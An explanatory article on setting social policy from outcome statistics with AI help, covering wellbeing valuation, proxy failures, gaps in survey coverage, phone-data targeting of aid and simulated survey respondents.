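# Setting social policy from population outcome statistics with AI

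## What it means to set policy from outcome statistics

Setting policy from outcome statistics means choosing between laws, programmes and budgets according to figures such as life expectancy, the reoffending rate or average life satisfaction. Each outcome statistic summarises how some part of life has gone for a group of people. Officials have long cited these statistics to argue for one policy over another. Governments and researchers are now building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help to gather the figures, add them up and estimate how each policy would change the total. Some of these systems also recommend a policy.

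In its full form, setting policy from outcome statistics is a repeating cycle. Officials measure outcomes across the population and combine the measurements into an objective, the formula that a system maximises when it compares policies. For each policy, they estimate the treatment effect, which is the difference between an outcome under the policy and what it would have been without it. Someone chooses the policy with the best score, and the government enacts it. Officials then measure outcomes again so that they can correct their earlier estimates.

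In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026), a former Downing Street official, describes a loop that failed at the measuring step. She reports that Britain's Ministry of Justice split the probation service in two in 2014 and gave low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies, whose pay depended on whether offenders reoffended. Reoffending data take two years to arrive and can't be attributed to a single provider, so the ministry could not adequately measure the result it was paying for and had no early signal that would have let it step in. It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. Instead, a slightly smaller proportion of offenders reoffended, but those who did committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. A system that maximised the fall in the proportion of offenders who reoffend would have counted the reform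 as a success.

### Where AI enters the loop

When evaluators have no comparison group, AI can help predict what would have happened without a policy. *AI in policy evaluation*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes how researchers used machine learning and economic theory to estimate what costs and emissions would have been without Britain's carbon tax on fossil-fired power plants. The OECD also cites academics who suggest that faster evaluation could let governments adjust policies almost in real time, but it finds that evaluators still make little use of AI.

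Predicting an outcome is easier than estimating what a policy does to it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that a police force with accurate forecasts of crime might observe more crimes and make more arrests without preventing any crime. To learn whether patrols deter crime, the force would have to experiment.

Researchers can use simulation and search when there are too many policy options to try. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) deals with policies against harms from AI itself. Participants evaluated the policies, experts assessed what each would cost to implement, and a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) estimated how much each would reduce the harm. A genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the best candidates from each round and recombines them, then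 explored a vast number of policy combinations. The researchers also varied the weights on cost, public input and harm to see how the results changed. The harm figures are the model's estimates, and nobody observed the policies in practice. The researchers say such simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them.

Language models also draft policy. *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), from the American institute RAND, describes a procedure in which a model writes a set of provisions, simulated stakeholders score them, and the model adopts the ideas that raise the score before repeating the cycle. In a test on a strategy against violent crime, this produced a more detailed draft, closer to the evidence, than a single request did. RAND considers such drafts fit only to start a discussion among people. The procedure resembles the policy loop, except that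 the scores come from simulated stakeholders instead of a real population.

### Informing, recommending and deciding

The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* counts machines that generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as AI systems. These outputs roughly match three degrees of delegation. A system can inform officials by giving them evidence or forecasts and leaving them to compare the options. It can recommend by ranking the options. It can also decide, in which case its output takes effect without anyone's approval.

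Policy Atlas, a tool from the British innovation foundation Nesta, informs policymakers by finding and summarising evidence on what other countries have tried. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) reports pilots in two government departments, the Cabinet Office with 10 users and the health department with 40. One user said that the tool saved a great deal of time in finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before.

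RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) describes an AI that makes recommendations to an imaginary county considering low-income housing on its east side. The AI compares plans, budgets and local conditions, concludes that the area also needs transitional housing and flood protection, and ranks other sites. Residents then object that the estimate of need looks low and overlooks the county's many domestic workers, and the AI revises its list. Policymakers make the final decision. Still, a ranking depends on how much weight flood risk gets relative to transport or growth, and an official who always approves the top entry accepts that weighting.

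Many agencies use software to decide individual cases, such as who is eligible for a benefit, under rules that people wrote. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe what can happen when such software leaves no room for discretion. An assessor recorded that an applicant for a state-provided caregiver had no foot problems, because the applicant was an amputee.

Setting policy means making rules rather than deciding individual cases. In what Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimisation, officials choose a target, such as the likelihood of crime in a district, and a computer uses past data to work out which criteria predict it and how much each should count. Officers may then apply the rule by hand and sign off every case, but much of the rule still came from the data.

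### What governments do in 2026

In the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 13 of 36 member countries reported using AI to support policymaking, while 31 reported using it for internal processes. Thirteen used generative AI to help write policy documents. Only 11 audited AI systems after deployment, and only 10 reported measuring what their AI had achieved. The answers cover 2023 and 2024 and leave out Germany and the United States, so they probably understate present use.

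The OECD's example of AI in policymaking is Parlex, a British tool for searching parliamentary debates. Britain has since closed it and other AI pilots, and the minister responsible said widely available products had superseded several of them, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). Britain is still developing Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations into themes. The government's page *Building better government* estimates that analysing these replies by hand takes about 75,000 working days a year and reports tests of Consult on 26 live consultations. Ireland's public service uses AI mainly to draft, summarise and process documents, according to a ministry paper quoted in The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). Japan is testing an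 application that drafts answers to questions from members of parliament, but officials still make the policy decisions and give final approval, according to UA.News' *Japan tests AI app for officials’ parliamentary responses*.

American agencies are using AI more in writing rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, going from idea to complete draft in 30 days. The Treasury has a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The legal scholar Bridget Dooling notes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings, so a person who wants to challenge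 a rule on that ground does not know which one to challenge. The National Archives has advised agencies to keep records of AI results that they rely on in decisions, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

None of these tools, as their makers describe them, maximises an outcome statistic. The plan closest to the full loop is that of the United Arab Emirates, whose government intends to use a regulatory intelligence system to track the effects of laws and propose amendments.

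### Three programmes for one region

In an example with invented figures, a region of 100,000 people must choose one of three programmes of equal cost. Programme A improves transport, B sets up a mental health service, and C limits late-night alcohol and gambling. The region's statisticians measure life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 and sort residents into three groups. The last three columns give each programme's yearly effect on one person's life satisfaction.

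| Group | People | Life satisfaction now | A: transport | B: mental health service | C: alcohol and gambling limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 4 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 7 | +0.32 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 8 | +0.30 | 0 | -0.2 |

A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Programme B is therefore worth one WELLBY a year to each member of group 1, and nothing to anyone else. Groups 2 and 3 do best under Programme A. Programme C is not the best option for any group, but it is second best for groups 1 and 2.

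The table contains outcomes (what happens to people) but not preferences (what people want or would choose). A resident of group 2 who likes a late drink may oppose C even though it would raise her life satisfaction by 0.3. Someone in group 3 may favour B out of concern for others while gaining nothing from it. A system that uses only outcome statistics ignores both opinions, which a vote would record.

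To compare the programmes, the region needs an objective. A simple one is

W = w₁n₁d₁ + w₂n₂d₂ + w₃n₃d₃

where n is the number of people in a group, d is the programme's effect on each of them, and w is the welfare weight: how much one unit of benefit to a given person counts in the total. If every weight is 1, a point counts the same whoever gains it. A weight of 2 for group 1 doubles the value of each gain there, and of each loss. Statisticians can count n and estimate d, but no measurement will give them w. The formula is one way to apply a social welfare function, a rule that turns the welfare levels of all individuals into one ranking of social states.

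Value specification means turning what people care about into an objective. When officials argue over a rule directly, they can bring in need, desert and other values during the discussion. Once they hand the rule to an optimiser, everything they care about has to fit into the target. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that composite targets quickly become unwieldy and are rarely debated robustly. Officials often settle for a proxy, a quantity they measure in place of the one that matters, as when police count arrests instead of crimes. But informal rules can hide their purpose too. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens and rarely made the reasons explicit. An explicit target would have forced the authorities to state what they were trying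 to achieve.

A high score for programme C would not be enough to oblige bars to close early. That requires authority, which is the standing to issue directives that people have a duty to follow. A council may have authority over licensing hours, but making accurate forecasts does not give a forecaster any. Legitimacy is the moral right to rule, and perceived legitimacy is whether people believe a ruler has that right. They can be mistaken, so residents may trust a system that has no right to govern them or resent a council that does.

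### The questions in order

An official who runs such a system, or an auditor who checks it, has to answer nine questions. They come in this order because a mistake in an early answer carries through to the later ones.

1. Which outcomes count, and how well do the figures stand for what people care about? The region counts life satisfaction and nothing else.
2. Do the figures cover everyone whom the policy would affect? If the survey misses homeless residents, group 1 may be larger than 20,000.
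3. How should gains to some people combine with losses to others?
4. Whose priorities do the weights express, especially if they come from past policies or from an AI model?
5. How reliable is each estimated effect, and did the search for the best policy favour an option whose estimate was too high? The gap between +0.32 and +0.3 for group 2 could easily be error.
6. Which parts of the decision belong to the public, and which can the system handle?
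7. What, if anything, gives the result authority over people who disagree with it?
8. When may the figures override a person's own choice? Programme C raises this directly, since it restricts what adults may do with their evenings and their money.
9. Who controls the objective, the data and the off switch, and what would stop them from using the system for their own ends?

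## Choosing which outcomes to count

A region choosing between transport, a mental health service and limits on late-night alcohol needs a common measure of their effects, and the measure it uses can determine which one it chooses. Economists have long used income. Health services count years of healthy life, and the British government has set a monetary value for a point of life satisfaction. Some philosophers would rather measure what people are able to do, and some statisticians would report several outcomes separately and let politicians weigh them.

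### The main candidates

Income is measured in the same unit as a programme's costs, and statisticians publish gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, every quarter. Counting income also means officials don't have to judge how people ought to live, because people choose how to spend it. But an extra £1,000 does more for a poor household than for a rich one, and a country can grow richer while its people's lives get worse. Healthy life expectancy in Northern America stalled in the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic, despite strong GDP growth, according to *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the United Nations' High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. A region that counted only income would probably favour programme A, because better transport gets people to work. It might score programme C as a loss, because bars and betting shops would take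 less money.

Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines how long people live with how healthy they are. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. The usual British health questionnaire asks about mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A health service can use QALYs to compare a hip operation with a cancer drug. QALYs also account for deaths, which a survey of the living cannot do. They would capture much of programme B's benefit but little of A's, since a shorter journey to work wouldn't change most people's answers to any of the five questions.

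Life satisfaction covers more than income or QALYs, because a person who rates her life as a whole takes account of her health, job, marriage and anything else that matters to her, and decides how much each counts. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) cites an estimate that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, on top of the effect of losing a wage. Moving from moderate to mild loneliness is associated with a gain of 0.7 points. A count of income or QALYs would miss most of both effects. But the answers hardly respond to small changes, and the Treasury warns that they will probably reflect a one-off event only if the survey follows soon after it.

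The economist Amartya Sen objected to counting either income or satisfaction. A disabled person may need far more money than her neighbour to get around the same town, and someone who has been poor all her life may have learned to be content with little. Sen proposed counting capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. In his example, a person who fasts and a person who starves eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. On this view, programme A benefits even residents who seldom take the bus. Programme C takes an option away, which counts against it even among people it makes more satisfied. Capabilities are harder to measure than behaviour, because surveys record what people do more easily than what they could have done. Someone also has to decide which capabilities to count. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum published a list of ten, while Sen preferred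 to leave the choice to public discussion.

### How the Treasury prices life satisfaction

Britain has gone furthest in turning life satisfaction into a figure that officials can compare with costs. Since 2011, the Office for National Statistics has asked a large sample of people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" Answers run from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Analysts estimate how many points a policy would add to people's answers, then multiply by the number of people and the number of years to get a total in WELLBYs. They value each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, and use a range of £10,000 to £16,000 to test how much the result depends on that value. A programme that raises one person's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years has a benefit of £2,600 a year, or £5,200 in total.

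The Treasury derived the lower figure from the government's value for a QALY, which was £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. It counted a year of healthy life as the gap between the score healthy people give their lives, about 8, and the score at which living is no better than being dead. One small British study put the second score at about 2. The Treasury thought this might be too high, because many more people report scores of 2 or below than die by suicide, so it assumed a score of 1. That makes a QALY worth seven points, and £70,158 divided by 7 is £10,023. With a score of 2, the result would have been about £11,700.

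The upper figure comes from income. The economist Daniel Fujiwara estimated how life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, which allows for the fact that a given sum matters less to richer people. Converted to the 0 to 10 scale, his coefficient is 1.96. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, one extra pound therefore raises life satisfaction by 1.96/30,673 of a point. Turning the fraction over gives the price of a whole point:

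£30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649

The Treasury rounded the two results to £10,000 and £16,000 and took the midpoint, £13,000, a value that no study found. The two methods measure different things, because the QALY value originally comes from surveys of what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death.

The compromise also leaves a mismatch, because a healthy year is worth £91,000 when counted as seven points of life satisfaction at the central price, but £70,158 as a QALY. A mental health service could therefore look 30% more valuable because an analyst chose WELLBYs over QALYs. The Treasury tells analysts to use QALYs where direct evidence on them exists, and not to add QALYs and WELLBYs together. Methods can also diverge on other kinds of harm. In a study for the water company Anglian Water, sewage flooding inside a home cost £145,220 per property when valued in WELLBYs, but £101,500 when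 researchers asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk.

Applied to the three programmes, the method gives these yearly values:

| Programme | Calculation | WELLBYs | At £10,000 | At £13,000 | At £16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transport | 60,000 × 0.32 + 20,000 × 0.30 | 25,200 | £252m | £327.6m | £403.2m |
| B: mental health service | 20,000 × 1.0 | 20,000 | £200m | £260m | £320m |
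| C: alcohol and gambling limits | 20,000 × 0.6 + 60,000 × 0.3 − 20,000 × 0.2 | 26,000 | £260m | £338m | £416m |

Programme C has the highest total, by 800 WELLBYs, or £10.4 million at the central price. The price doesn't affect the ranking, because all three programmes cost the same and every total is multiplied by the same price. It does affect whether a programme is worth its cost. If each programme cost £300 million a year, C would be worth funding at £13,000 per WELLBY but not at £10,000. The totals use a welfare weight of 1 for everyone.

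British departments have applied the method widely, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*. A 2022 government strategy used it to estimate that raising life satisfaction in the bottom quarter of places to the national average would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion. The estimate does not show which policy would close that gap or how much it would cost.

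### What the 2026 Green Book keeps

The Green Book is the manual that British officials must follow when they propose significant public spending. The February 2026 edition, the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), keeps QALYs as the unit for health and leaves the definition of the WELLBY unchanged. Officials still have to look up the WELLBY's value in the separate wellbeing guidance. In June an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that she pointed to the 2021 document and the new Green Book but did not promise a revision. The value of £13,000 per WELLBY therefore still applies, though officials have to convert it to the prices of the year they are working in.

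Regional leaders had complained for years that the Treasury's methods held back investment outside London and the south-east, and a review found that officials relied too heavily on the ratio of benefits to costs. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) describes the new rules, which bar officials from rejecting a proposal merely because its ratio falls below some threshold. Officials must also consider risks, effects that nobody can price, and who gains and loses.

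Under another rule, officials may use summary figures to compare different ways of meeting one objective, but not to compare proposals with different objectives. If programme A exists to get people to work and programme C exists to reduce disorder, the table above is not a legitimate ranking. The region could use it only after declaring that all three programmes share the aim of raising life satisfaction. This is a political choice, and the region would have to make it before calculating anything.

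The choice of outcome also affects how much the future counts. Officials discount later benefits, giving them less weight than immediate ones. The usual rate is 3.5% a year, but HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets 1.5% for effects on health and life, because a year of life, unlike an extra pound, does not lose value as people grow richer. The 2021 guidance applies the lower rate to WELLBYs as well. A benefit that arrives in 30 years keeps 64% of its value at 1.5% and 36% at 3.5%, so a project with distant benefits looks much better if officials count them as wellbeing rather than income. The gap may narrow, since two academics who reviewed the higher rate for the Treasury have recommended cutting it to 3.0%.

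### Thirty-one indicators or one index

The UN group chose a dashboard of 31 indicators rather than a single price. Member states had asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP, and the Secretary-General appointed 14 experts in May 2025 to recommend them, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026). The experts published the dashboard a year later. It includes life satisfaction alongside household income, healthy life expectancy, homicides, loneliness, fine particles in city air, and the share of time that people spend on unpaid housework and care. Some indicators track what a country leaves to later generations, such as its natural resources and trust between people. Close to half of the 31 come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015, so many countries already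 collect the data.

The High-Level Expert Group also argued that torture, forced disappearances and crimes against humanity cannot meaningfully be reduced to metrics, and that indicators of peace and human rights need legal safeguards and qualitative monitoring alongside them. A WELLBY total has no such protection. If a policy under which the police tortured a few suspects made enough people slightly more satisfied, the total could rise.

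The experts nevertheless saw good reasons for a single index. When health improves and the environment deteriorates, a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall. A single number is easier to report and to hold a government to, which largely explains GDP's influence on public debate. People the group consulted warned that GDP could remain the default if the alternative were too complicated. An index also forces its designers to state how much of one outcome they would give up for another.

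That last advantage also creates a problem, because there is no agreed way to set the weights. Designers can derive them from statistical patterns in the data, but this hides the value judgements. They can weight every dimension equally, as the UN's Human Development Index does with health, education and income, but nothing justifies treating one standardised unit of health as equal to one of education. Experts can choose the weights openly, but the result then depends on which experts take part and how the question is framed. Researchers can also infer the weights from people's own preferences, but these are hard to measure. The group considered two designs. The first adjusts average household income for inequality. The second makes the same adjustment, then lowers the result where health or other outcomes fall short of a benchmark. The group could not agree on either design and recommended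 further work on a small set of headline indicators.

Software cannot rank policies by itself using only 31 separate figures. It can discard a policy that does worse than another on every indicator, but few real choices are that easy. For the rest it needs weights, minimum levels that every policy must meet, or a person to make the final choice. Life satisfaction answers also depend on weights, but respondents apply them in their own heads, so researchers can only estimate them afterwards by studying how the answers vary with income, health and work.

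### Whether every point on the scale is equal

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that going from 4 to 5 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. The Treasury explicitly assumes this, and also that a point means the same for everybody. But the survey only shows that someone who answers 8 is more satisfied than if she had answered 7, not how much more.

The distance between answers can decide which group comes out ahead. Suppose everyone in one town answers 7, while in another town half answer 5 and half answer 8. The averages are 7 and 6.5, so the first town looks more satisfied. Now suppose the step from 7 to 8 reflects three times as large a difference in satisfaction as the other steps. An analyst should then relabel 8 as 10, which raises the second town's average to 7.5 and puts it ahead of the first.

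Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argued that this problem affects nearly the whole field. Researchers can safely rank groups by average happiness only under strict conditions, and Bond and Lang rejected those conditions in nine prominent areas of happiness research. Even the usual statistical models yield a firm ranking only if happiness varies by exactly the same amount within both groups. Otherwise, stretching the scale in a suitable way can reverse the ranking.

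If one group has the larger share of people at or above every possible score, no relabelling of the scale can put it behind. *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* gives a simple test for this that researchers can run on their own estimates. Researchers can also compare medians. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) points out that the person in the middle of the ranking stays there however the scale is stretched. According to *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019), many published estimates still hold if readers take them as statements about the median. But the median is little help in choosing a policy. The median resident of the region belongs to group 2 and answers 7, and Programme B would leave that answer unchanged while giving 20,000 people a full extra point each.

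Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, looked for evidence that people's ratings of their own satisfaction measure something real. They used about 700,000 observations of people in Britain, Germany and Australia, collected over two to three decades. The less satisfied people were with their home, partner, job or health, the more likely they were to move house, separate, change jobs or go to hospital the following year, and the relationship was close to a straight line. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts about income, employment, education and family.

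The margins were often tiny, and two of the three failures concerned hospital visits. A linear relationship between answers and actions also doesn't prove that the answers are evenly spaced, because the relationship between feelings and actions might not be linear. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if two curves cancelled out across so many parts of life. The study makes it hard to dismiss the answers as arbitrary, but it doesn't settle whether two people who feel the same would give the same number.

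The most useful evidence for a government is *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025), which examines how uneven the scale would have to be before a result changed. It scores unevenness from 0, where all steps are equal, to 1, where a single step covers the whole scale. In its experiments, many respondents used the scale evenly or nearly so, and extreme departures were rare. Kaiser and Lepinteur also re-ran the analyses from 73 published papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates. If the steps can be any size, about 60% of the results can change sign. If unevenness is limited to a plausible amount, about 25% can, and the share is lower for precise estimates and natural experiments.

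The relative sizes of effects are much less certain. The income needed to make up for a spell of unemployment varies substantially even under mild unevenness, and the Treasury's £15,649 is the same kind of ratio. This matters more for policy than the reversals do, because a government choosing between programmes already expects most of them to help and needs to know which helps more.

A slightly uneven scale can change how the three programmes rank. Suppose one step between 4 and 5 is worth *k* steps higher up the scale. Programme A still scores 25,200, since it does nothing for group 1, but B now scores 20,000*k* and C scores 12,000*k* + 14,000. A scores highest if *k* is below 0.93, C if it is between 0.93 and 1.75, and B if it is above 1.75. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, a *k* of 0.93 amounts to an unevenness of less than 0.01, and 1.75 to about 0.07. They describe scales with a score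 of 0.1 as still fairly close to even. C's narrow lead over A is therefore very weak evidence that C is better, and even B, which came last by a wide margin, could turn out best if people answer in ordinary ways.

### When a proxy stands in for the wrong thing

A proxy can be precise and still measure something other than what officials care about. American health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one such algorithm, of a kind that affects millions of patients. They found that among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

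The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and its users relied on that prediction to judge how much care the patient needed. But Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

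They took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients, as Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* recounts. Together they tried a target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. The new target is still a proxy, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

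In the hospital case, cost was already a poor measure of need before anyone used the software. Other proxies work well until someone makes them a target. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials try to use them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. One cause is that people change what they do, as when a school drills its pupils for the test. Another is that a system searching thousands of policies for the highest score will tend to find unusual ones where the proxy and the real goal differ, even if the two agree across ordinary policies.

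Average life satisfaction in the region is 6.6. Programme C, the best of the three, would raise it to 6.86. If rents rose and drove out half of group 1, the average among those who remained would reach 6.89, although nobody's life had improved and 10,000 people had lost their homes. A system that maximised the average would rank this above all three programmes. Counting WELLBYs for everyone who lived there at the start would close this loophole, as long as statisticians kept surveying the people who left.

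Auditors can look for signs of such failures even when nobody has falsified a figure. The test that exposed the health algorithm also works elsewhere. It compares people with the same proxy value to see whether some groups are worse off on a direct measure. Auditors can also check outcomes close to the target but outside it, such as the number of offences per reoffender in the British probation reform. Other warning signs are a figure that improves mainly because different people are being counted, and results that cluster just above the level that earns a reward.

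Kaiser and Oswald's work suggests a further check on life satisfaction scores, because dissatisfied people leave their jobs and homes more often than satisfied people do. If scores rose after the region adopted its target but people kept leaving at the same rate, residents might have learned to give higher answers without their lives changing much. Such checks depend on data outside the objective, which is a practical reason to keep a dashboard even where a single total ranks the policies. Policymakers will be tempted to add each useful check to the formula, but doing so makes it a target too.

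## Making sure the figures cover everyone

A good measure of life satisfaction still gives the wrong total if it leaves out the people whom a policy helps most. Suppose the region's survey misses 30% of group 1, the 20,000 residents with the lowest life satisfaction. Statisticians then count only 14,000 of them, and programme C, the limits on late-night alcohol and gambling, appears to produce

14,000 × 0.6 + 60,000 × 0.3 − 20,000 × 0.2 = 22,400 WELLBYs

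a year instead of 26,000. Programme A does nothing for group 1, so its total stays at 25,200 and it now comes first. Programme B falls from 20,000 to 14,000.

A much smaller gap would change the result. C loses its lead once more than 1,333 people in group 1, about 7% of the group, are missing. Scaling the survey up to the known population of 100,000 would not help, because it multiplies every programme's total by the same factor.

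### How people drop out of the data

Household surveys usually start from a list of addresses, so they miss people who sleep in hostels, in cars or on friends' sofas. Government records miss others. Devpolicy, a blog on development policy, points out that a salaried worker leaves records of wages, taxes and insurance contributions, while someone who sells food from home or works only at harvest may leave almost none. Some people also have a reason to stay out of the records. After Indonesia introduced cash transfers that depended partly on employment status, formal employment fell by around 8% in the first year, probably because people near the cut-off feared losing future payments if they took a job the government could see.

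Many people refuse to answer surveys. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of the panel members it approached completed the survey, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pollsters give extra weight to underrepresented groups, which works if the people who answer resemble those who refuse within each group. It fails if, say, depressed people of every age and education level are less likely to respond.

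Statisticians can also remove people by accident. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on Pew's test of three ways to screen out fake respondents in online polls. One of them, checking names against the voter file, made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents.

Other people are in the data, but an average doesn't show how they fare. Group 2 gains 0.3 points per person from programme C. That average would be the same if 3,000 bar workers lost half a point each and the other 57,000 people gained 0.34.

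### Estimating poverty from phone records

Where governments lack income records, they often use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from things an interviewer can check, such as its size, its roof and whether it owns a fridge. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries target aid this way, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). But interviewers have to visit every household, which may take too long in an emergency.

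When Togo launched Novissi in 2020, it had no register of household incomes and its last census was nine years old. Novissi was an emergency programme that paid people about $10 every two weeks through their phones. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers helped extend it to the rural poor. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. They then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers who appeared to live there and gave each one a proxy means test score. Finally, they trained a machine-learning model to predict that score from a person's calls, texts, mobile data and payments, and applied it to the other subscribers.

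The programme could afford to pay 29% of those who registered, so the researchers tested what share of the poorest 29% each method would reach. The phone model would have reached 47% of them. Paying everyone in the poorest cantons would have reached 33%, paying everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) 39%, and a lottery about 30%.

That test treated the proxy means test as the truth, although it explains only 48% of the variation in household consumption. In a simulated national programme, checked against measured consumption, the phone model identified 50% of the poorest and choosing by canton identified 48%. Aiken and colleagues attribute the smaller gain mainly to geography, because knowing where people live helps considerably in predicting who is poor across a whole country but helps little within the poorest cantons.

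Everyone in these tests had a phone. In Togo's national survey, 71% of rural men owned one but only 33% of rural women did, and 15% of people lived in a household without a phone. Households that gave interviewers no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. People could register their own SIM card on a borrowed phone, so ownership figures overstate the exclusion somewhat. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly reject women more often than men. But they could only check households whose phones appeared in the records, so a woman left out because she had no phone did not count as an error.

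Phone data did less well in Bangladesh. In 2023 the charity GiveDirectly gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in three southern sub-districts. For *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues surveyed 5,006 households there about what they consumed, and obtained phone records from all four operators for those who consented. They trained a model based on phone records and a proxy means test on three quarters of the households, tested both on the rest, and repeated this with 100 different splits. They also asked 12 to 25 residents in each of 180 neighbourhoods to rank households by need.

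The aim was to find the poorest 21%. The proxy means test found 52% of them, the phone model 32%, the residents 26% and a lottery 21%. The residents may have defined need differently, since they were more likely than either model to choose widows and widowers.

Bangladesh's 32% is not directly comparable with Togo's 47%, because the Bangladesh programme covered a smaller share of people, in a small area where households were more alike. The researchers also ranked the 6% of households without usable phone records last, so the poor among them counted as misses. In Bangladesh, though, the 4% of households without a phone were no poorer than the rest. Missing phone data therefore meant something different in each country, and only a household survey could show what it meant.

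Phone data can still be the better choice when money is short. A proxy means test cost $1.25 per household in Bangladesh and about $4 in Togo, while scoring one more person from phone data costs almost nothing, which leaves more money for benefits. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues estimate that phone data would do the most good in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. But the models need regular updating. In Togo, using a model and phone records that were about 18 months old reduced the share of payments going to the poor by 10–14%, which cancelled most of the gain over geographic targeting.

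### Using a language model as the respondent

Some researchers and companies now simulate the people they survey. In silicon sampling, a researcher describes a person to a language model, such as a woman in her thirties with a degree, and asks it to answer a questionnaire as she would. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces a silicon sample. A digital twin represents one real person, so the model also receives facts about that person, often including earlier survey answers. Other researchers put simulated people into artificial economies to test taxes.

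Silicon samples are already in commercial use. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the news site Axios cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a company that polls simulated people, and Axios did not at first label it as simulated.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an encouraging early study that built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The study reported that the twins matched people's answers on a major American survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. But each twin required an interview with the person it represented, so a government could not use this method for people it has failed to reach.

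In 2026 Pew built AI twins of its own panel members and had them retake three surveys from that year. Because every respondent had a twin, Pew could compare results for any group, as in an ordinary poll (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins missed the real results by 12 percentage points on average. They did worst for Republicans, Black adults, people without a college education and people who seldom use the internet. *Appendix B* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 came within five points of the real results on partly different questions, so one model's success on a question is weak evidence that another will get it right.

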